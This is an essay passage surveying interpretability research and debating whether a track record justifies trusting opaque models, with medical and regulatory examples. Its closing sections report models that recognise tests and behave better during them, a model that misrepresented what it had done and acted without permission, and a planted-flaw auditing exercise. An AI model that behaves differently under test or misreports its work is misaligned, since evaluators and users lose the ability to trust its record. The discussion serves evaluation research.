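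The other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence each other found some real connections, but in one game it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influenced other storage. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. None of this led to the textbook account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers through an arithmetic unit.

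Jonas and Kording already had a perfect wiring diagram and a complete record of the chip's activity, so more data would not have helped. But they describe their use of the methods as naive, and the games used many parts of the chip at once. They note that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can often arrange this by training a network on one task. They can also practise on transformers that Tracr has compiled from known programs.

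### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

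The smallest such network it describes has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the task is just to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a tidier version written by hand. If the numbers are x₀ and x₁, this version gives the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁. For 3 and 5 the scores are 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first position. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't balance perfectly, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, when the two numbers are almost equal.

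ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights instead of from test results. It scores these estimates in two ways.

One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing power. A tester who ran the 10-weight network on 13,000 random pairs would expect one mistake but could easily see none or two. A decent estimate of the error rate therefore takes tens of thousands of samples, whereas ARC produced one with a handful of calculations.

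The other is surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of luck an explanation doesn't account for. Checking a weight's sign adds one bit, because the weight could have been positive or negative. ARC checked ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), made four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and found two pairs of coefficients that were equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It considers 40 bits of selection plausible for this network, though it has no exact figure.

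The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC roughly matched sampling on this network and believes it has more or less understood how the network works.

ARC has not fully recovered the algorithm of a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It worked out what 5 of the network's 16 units do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Others depend on what the maximum would be without one particular recent number, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum.

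Using this idea, ARC wrote a 22-unit network that is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained one. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to its own, and its approximations got worse for the more complex units. So knowing a better way to do the task isn't enough to explain how a particular network does it. People who took up ARC's challenge online soon described more of the units, partly by fitting formulas to the units' observed activity, but ARC wants an estimate that follows from the weights. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

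### From an explanation to a proof

A proof is a stricter test than an estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were 99.92% accurate on average.

They use a single attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. In the list 9, 12, 10, 11, the 12 gets about 71% of the attention, so the network usually outputs it.

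There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Gross and colleagues could run a network on all of them, and they compared this with shorter proofs that relied on their explanation:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Check groups of lists by their worst case | 70.2% | about 2 million |

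The middle proof works because a one-layer transformer without MLPs that is right on certain simpler lists must also be right on every list that mixes their numbers. The shortest proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, which allows many small numbers to be treated as one group.

The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In an ordinary ablation, researchers might replace the unexplained part with its average value, but a proof must allow for whatever value harms performance most. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in practice, which would be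 a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

The proofs are still a good way to grade explanations. Proofs of about the same length gave higher guarantees for networks whose attention followed the simple account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because the guarantee measures how accurate an explanation is and the length of the proof measures how simple it is.

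One way round the obstacle is to estimate typical errors instead of allowing for the worst ones. ARC's researchers have done this for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Their method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts from statistics of the inputs, such as averages and how much values vary together, and calculates how each layer changes them. In networks 256 units wide, the best estimates had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

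A random network contains no learned algorithm to recover. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network as a structured part, which training selected, plus a remainder that behaves as if random. They leave this to future work, and finding the structured part is the difficult step.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

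They then set 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest group of units that could still do it with all the others frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal that indicates any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

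A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because few people would have guessed the failure from the model's normal behaviour.

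However, these readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, training the sparse model alongside it with converters between the two at each layer. When they changed the "which kind" signal in the sparse model and converted the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights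 in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary model, Pythia-70M.

### Tracing one answer in a large language model

Companies can't retrain their best models to be sparse, so researchers look for simpler descriptions of existing models. The main difficulty is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern spread over many units.

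Sparse autoencoders, which turned up the extra curve detectors in InceptionV1, try to separate these patterns. They learn to rebuild a layer's values from a much larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to trace how features affect one another, using diagrams called attribution graphs. They make a graph as follows:

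1. They train a replacement model, in which sparse features take over the job of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run a prompt and record which features become active. To name a feature, they look at other texts that activate it.
3. The features never reproduce the original values exactly, so the researchers add an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the features missed. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
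4. With these things fixed, each feature affects later ones in simple proportion to its activity. The researchers calculate every such effect and remove the small ones, which leaves a graph from the prompt to the answer.
5. They change some of the features in the original model to check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In a well-known example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the graph and suggests that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

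The error terms make the output match without explaining it, so the graph has a gap if much of an answer passes through them. Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph then can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Gao and colleagues add that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Haiku, estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they said, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

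In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for the internal values that a model can put into words. They used the Jacobian lens, named after the table that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how internal values affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that a model is ready to express. The researchers argue that these values work like a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

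Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. If the comparison is right, the lens gives access to an important part of a model's computation. But most of the processing would happen outside the workspace, so even reading the workspace perfectly would not recover the whole algorithm.

### Several explanations for one network

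All these methods assume there is one correct explanation to find. Maxime Méloux and colleagues questioned this in 2025. They studied networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation, and they found many explanations that fitted perfectly.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and a network has two units:

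P = ReLU(a + b) and Q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network outputs 1 if P − 2Q is above 0.5, which happens when exactly one input is 1. One explanation is that P means "at least one input is 1", Q means "both inputs are 1", and the network checks for P without Q. Another is that P counts the 1s, Q is the carry, and the network computes the last digit of a binary sum. Both explanations correctly predict the network's output for every input, even if someone replaces P or Q with its value from another input, so we can't use these experiments to choose between them.

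Sun and Toneva describe the general problem as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. This problem affects both researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network and those who start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable in the example, where either explanation would do, but less reassuring when two explanations have passed the same tests and disagree about untested inputs. A wider range of tests would help. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the two accounts of P and Q might also count as one algorithm at a coarser level.

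### Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, their features should be useful in practice. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, the simpler kind of classifier that decoded plans in the Sokoban network. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 100 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders.

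Defenders reply that these tests favour probes. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and collecting labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find a concept nobody had thought of. Kenny Peng and colleagues made this argument later in 2025, recommending sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. This seems right, but discovering concepts is a more modest goal than recovering an algorithm. The suggested features still have to pass the harder tests. Circuits built from such features can also be too large to read. Gao and colleagues mention one method whose circuits have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

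### Letting machines do the work

Explaining a simple circuit by hand takes a day, so people can't explain a large model that way. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a program that removes connections one by one and leaves out those that hardly affect the result. The program finds where a computation happens, but a person still has to explain what the parts do.

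In the same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual units in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 read texts that activated a unit and wrote a short description of it, then used only that description to predict the unit's activity on other texts. Of 307,200 units, only a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In 2024, researchers at MIT introduced MAIA, an AI agent that forms a hypothesis about a unit in an image model, makes images to test it and revises the hypothesis based on the results.

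More capable agents should do better, but Gao and colleagues suspect that the main limit is the lack of good basic units for describing a network's computations. They hope sparse circuits can provide them. The results are also hard to check, because an agent can write convincing descriptions much faster than people can test them. Objective scores are therefore especially useful. For example, an agent that claimed to understand ARC's 432-weight network would have to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does.

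## Can a system be trusted on its record without knowing how it works?

A good record justifies trust in a system only while people use it under conditions like those that produced the record. People can change the conditions without noticing, as researchers nearly did in a 1990s study of pneumonia patients. Unlike some models, theirs could not recognise a test and behave differently during it, so the case shows how a good record can mislead even when testing does not change a system's behaviour.

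### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient one weight and adds up the results. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

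The researchers also tried a system that learns readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

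Accuracy tests couldn't reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that puts their risk at 5% is right about the test patients. But if the hospital sends them home because 5% is low, 20% of them die. A model that put the risk at 20% would be safer to use but score worse on the test.

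The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also got extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

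About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with a more accurate kind of readable model:

log odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Training sets the constant b and the shape of every f and g. A doctor can look at each f as a graph and each g, which covers a pair of features, as a coloured map. The pneumonia model has 46 single features and 10 pairs. A patient with log odds of −2.2 has a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the log odds, so if nothing else changes, they rise to −1.2, which is a risk of 23%.

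On 4,352 test patients, this model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that are hard to interpret. It had also learned the asthma pattern, which was obvious from the graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed lower risk too. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the original study, and they may have the same cause. Doctors can delete a suspicious term or redraw its graph.

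People still need subject knowledge to interpret a readable model. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations, not causes, and doctors supplied the explanation about intensive care. Whether the asthma term is a mistake also depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under normal care.

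### Arguments that a record is enough

Doctors already rely on many things they can't explain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Applied to AI, the comparison gives this argument:

1. Doctors are justified in prescribing some drugs without knowing how they work.
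2. Their justification comes from clinical trials and from regulators who check the results.
3. Opaque models can go through similar trials and checks.
4. Therefore doctors can be justified in relying on an opaque model.

Doctors have also sometimes trusted mechanisms too much. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles, on the theory that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later found that women lived just as long after smaller operations.

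Babic and colleagues add that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. But the example also supports the view that trust requires understanding, because people can object to the sports-car rule only if they know about it, and good average results might never reveal it. Babic and colleagues don't think accuracy is enough either, and want a moral justification for how a system distributes benefits and harms.

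*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper in which the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. Her first premise is that people want to understand a model for the sake of something else, such as justifying its decisions or preventing discrimination. Her second is that they can often achieve these aims in other ways, for example by comparing a model's error rates for different groups. She concludes that a model's opacity is not a problem in its own right. The second premise is the weaker one, because comparing error rates only works for groups that somebody has thought of, and the pneumonia researchers were worried about groups they hadn't thought of.

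The most developed version is computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medicine:

1. People are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time.
2. They can establish this from four kinds of evidence: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.
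3. None of this evidence requires anyone to follow the algorithm's steps.
4. Therefore doctors can be justified in believing the results of an opaque algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma also object to explaining an opaque model with a second program, because people then have to trust that the second program describes the first correctly. This is a good objection to added explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that is readable from the start. Durán and Jongsma also say that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the third premise.

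Their conclusion is about whether to believe an algorithm's result, and it doesn't settle how to act on that result. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors may both accept the warning and try to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find the argument partly persuasive but still see reasons for fear. They too discuss the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

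### Readable models and weak links

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models, and that doing so does not usually reduce accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved accuracy much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

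Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. She compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar accuracy.

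This is a strong argument against COMPAS but a weak one against neural networks. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The pneumonia data support her view better, because the readable model was about as accurate as the neural networks had been. Babic and colleagues note that nobody may be able to find a simple model that does as well as a neural network on images and text, and that in some cases none may exist. Rudin thinks designers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but such models are much less transparent than a list of three rules.

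Rudin argues against added explanations. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong about a tenth of the decisions, and users don't know which tenth. Her argument also applies to images, where heat maps mark the parts that influenced the output but don't show what the model did with them. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

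Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that people can learn about the world from a model without following its inner details, as long as they know in general terms which features it relies on and have independent evidence connecting those features to what they want to understand. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Her claim is about understanding a phenomenon rather than trusting a prediction, but it fits the pneumonia case well. The rule "asthma lowers risk" was easy to read, but its readers did not know at first that low death rates among asthmatic patients reflected their treatment. Mechanism still matters on Sullivan's view, because somebody has to find out which features the model uses.

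### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical imaging is a harder case for both sides, because the most accurate models are opaque and often learn shortcuts. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Their best network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

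About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A rule based only on an image's source therefore has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. Networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images. Some of the clues had nothing to do with anatomy. Rudin mentions that one network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. Hospitals tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department.

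Zech and colleagues noticed this problem using an opaque network, heat maps and images from another hospital, although Rudin says it would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even an added explanation. The heat map was informative because the area it marked contained a printed word. It would have been less useful if the network had relied on a slight difference in contrast between two scanners. The record from the first two hospitals was misleading, and a broader record revealed the drop in accuracy but not its cause.

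Newer models have similar problems. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft used medical benchmarks to test leading models that accept both images and text. The models often gave the right answer even after the researchers removed the image. On questions chosen because they require the image, several models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

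### When conditions change

The disagreement is about whether future cases will resemble past ones. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of ordinary images and 60% of images from an unusual scanner. If 2% of the test images come from that scanner, overall accuracy is 97.2%. At a hospital where 40% of the images come from it, accuracy falls to 82.8%. Anyone who kept separate scores for the two kinds of image could have predicted the drop without knowing how the model works.

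Separate scores don't help when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. A hospital following the model in the pneumonia study would have seen the same kind of asthmatic patients, with the same symptoms, but treated them differently. Breaking down the old results wouldn't show the death rate of asthmatic patients who stay at home.

Knowing the mechanism matters most when a model is used at a new hospital. Someone who knows that a network reads the word "portable" can predict trouble at a hospital that labels its images differently, while someone who has only the record won't find out until the errors appear. The comparison with drugs is also weakest here, because human bodies differ much less between hospitals than scanners, record-keeping and treatment habits do, so a drug's record carries over more easily than a model's. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly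 argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may stop them from generalising or stop clinicians from using them well.

Nobody can currently explain in full how a large image network works. Hospitals that want the accuracy of such a network have to rely on its track record, along with whatever researchers can find out about how parts of it work.

### Trials, outside tests and monitoring

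A randomised trial is the most convincing of several ways hospitals can make a system's record more informative. It compares patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. According to results published in 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group later had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results were good evidence that screening with AI was no worse, and radiologists had 44% fewer images to read.

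Learning this did not require knowing how the network worked. But the trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, so it is weaker evidence about other settings or later versions of the software. A trial can also miss rare harms, or harms to a small group that don't show up in the average. And a trial that randomly sent asthmatic pneumonia patients home would have exposed the asthma rule only after some of them died.

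External validation, or testing a model on data from places that weren't involved in its training, is cheaper and puts no patients at risk. It revealed the drop in accuracy in Indiana, but it misses a shortcut that also works in the new place. If a second hospital had also sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care, the asthma rule would have held in its records too.

Monitoring a system in use can catch changes that nobody expected, but only after some patients have been affected. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a hospital will see about three extra errors in its next 100 cases, which could easily be chance. Using the system also changes the outcomes used to judge it. If doctors respond to a correct warning about a premature baby by giving antibiotics, and no infection develops, the warning looks like a false alarm.

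### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on this kind of evidence. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must manage risks, use suitable data, document the design, keep logs, achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after release. The system must also be transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output, and people must be able to oversee it. For some decisions, the people affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

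None of these duties explicitly requires anyone to know what steps the trained weights carry out. The documentation must cover the system's general logic and main design choices, which a developer can describe without reverse-engineering the network. Courts or standards bodies could still interpret "sufficiently transparent" more strictly.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, a group that included most medical devices under the original Act. The Act does not contain the stricter rule that Rudin had proposed for certain high-stakes decisions, which would ban an opaque model whenever a readable one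 performs equally well. It also omits her milder alternative, which would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable ones are on the same task.

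## Is testing enough when a model may behave differently under test?

Testing isn't enough for a model that can recognise tests, because it may behave well only during them. Looking inside the model can help, but nobody can yet do this thoroughly enough to replace testing. Researchers disagree about how much more they can learn this way and how useful a partial understanding is.

The pneumonia models received a list of facts about a patient, and nothing in the list indicated whether anyone would act on the prediction. A language model's input often contains clues about whether it is a test, which might describe an invented company and leave a password in plain view. Training can produce a network that responds to these clues, just as it produced one that responded to the word "portable" on an X-ray.

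### Grown more than built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, start from how training works. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the code that trains a model, and they learn by experiment which changes to it produce more capable models.
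2. When they demand a new ability, the optimiser adjusts billions of numbers until it finds an answer that mostly works. No engineer chose that answer for a reason.
3. Engineers who don't know what the answer is have far less ability to shape how the model behaves.

They add that experts who claim to understand AI because "we built it" usually know a lot about training but very little about the model it produces.

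The first two steps fit the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. The third is also true, but it allows some control. Changing only the weight decay let Nanda and colleagues control whether their network learned to add. However, they could check their network on every pair of numbers, and no developer can check a language model in every situation where it will be used.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of AI systems as "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not where each branch goes. Likewise, training might produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power that nobody asked for. Developers look for such tendencies by talking to their models. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether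 they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable.

He also thinks the lack of internal evidence makes it hard to show that the danger is real. Nobody has caught a model in the middle of a deceitful plan outside somewhat artificial experiments, so people have to judge theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable.

A network can learn something other than what its developers intended and still pass their tests, as the X-ray networks and the network that judged reachability with a fixed cutoff did. Whether only an internal examination would reveal the difference is a separate question that needs different evidence. For ordinary shortcuts, another test is often enough, as images from Indiana were for the X-ray networks. Internal examination is more plausibly necessary for a model that can tell a test from real use, because a new test may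 not expose it either.

### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that measured awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Such measurements usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, so they can miss cases where the model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them.

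Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it treats as real, and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in only 0.8% of them. If it recognises every test, testers see no misbehaviour however many tests they run, so their results put no upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in real use.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then partly suppressed this recognition by changing the model's internal activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

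The team used a steering vector, which researchers can make from just two prompts:

1. They write one prompt that looks like a test and a similar one that doesn't.
2. They run the model on both and record the internal values at a chosen layer.
3. They subtract one list of values from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
4. They run the alignment tests again, and each time subtract some multiple of the vector from that layer's values.

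If the layer had only three values, the prompts might give (4, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 2), and the vector would be their difference, (3, 0, 1). If the layer holds (5, 2, 2) during a later test, subtracting the vector leaves (2, 2, 1). Real layers have thousands of values, but the arithmetic is the same. The subtraction doesn't require anyone to know how the model detects that it is being tested.

This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that the true rate was 8%. The model probably still recognised some tests, and changing a model's activations can make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One way to check is to subtract a random vector of the same size, which should have much less effect if the original vector concerns tests.

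Tests also miss problems for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that none of the company's existing tests had captured. A model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen.

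Tests do sometimes find deception. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. The newer model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). So the claim that only an internal examination can reveal deception is too strong. But these tests could only catch deception that the model still showed while being tested.

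### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can test detection methods on a model with a deliberately planted flaw, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in 2025. Amodei writes that a "red team" introduced a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

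This kind of experiment is valuable because the experimenters know the right answer and can reject a convincing but false explanation, which nobody can do for a model whose aims are unknown. But the result doesn't isolate what the interpretability tools contributed, because the teams could have learned much of what they needed in other ways. The blue teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a developer examining a new model doesn't know that and has to decide when to stop looking.

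A planted flaw may also be unusually easy to expose by questioning the model. One reader of an essay by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that companies put far more effort into a commercial model's friendly manner than researchers put into an experimental one's, so the commercial model's answers may reveal less about it. If so, the experiments underestimate the value of internal evidence for real products. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some methods that rely on outputs could still work.

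### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is mostly a waste of effort. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists get further in predicting rain by studying larger patterns, such as pressure systems, than by following every molecule. A model also has a huge number of parts with many weak connections, and may have no steps that a person could follow.

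They also argue that a leading model is too large to explain fully in a short description. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and these will tend to be the rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

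Finally, they review the field's record, which they consider very poor:

- Heat maps for image models barely changed when researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random values.
- A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used another collection of texts.
- DeepMind spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts it identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

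The argument from size is a convincing objection to explaining a whole model at once, but people often ask narrower questions. Gao and colleagues, for example, could predict a mistake from the bracket circuit alone. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a model that deceives people only in unusual circumstances could do so using parts that any reasonable summary would omit.

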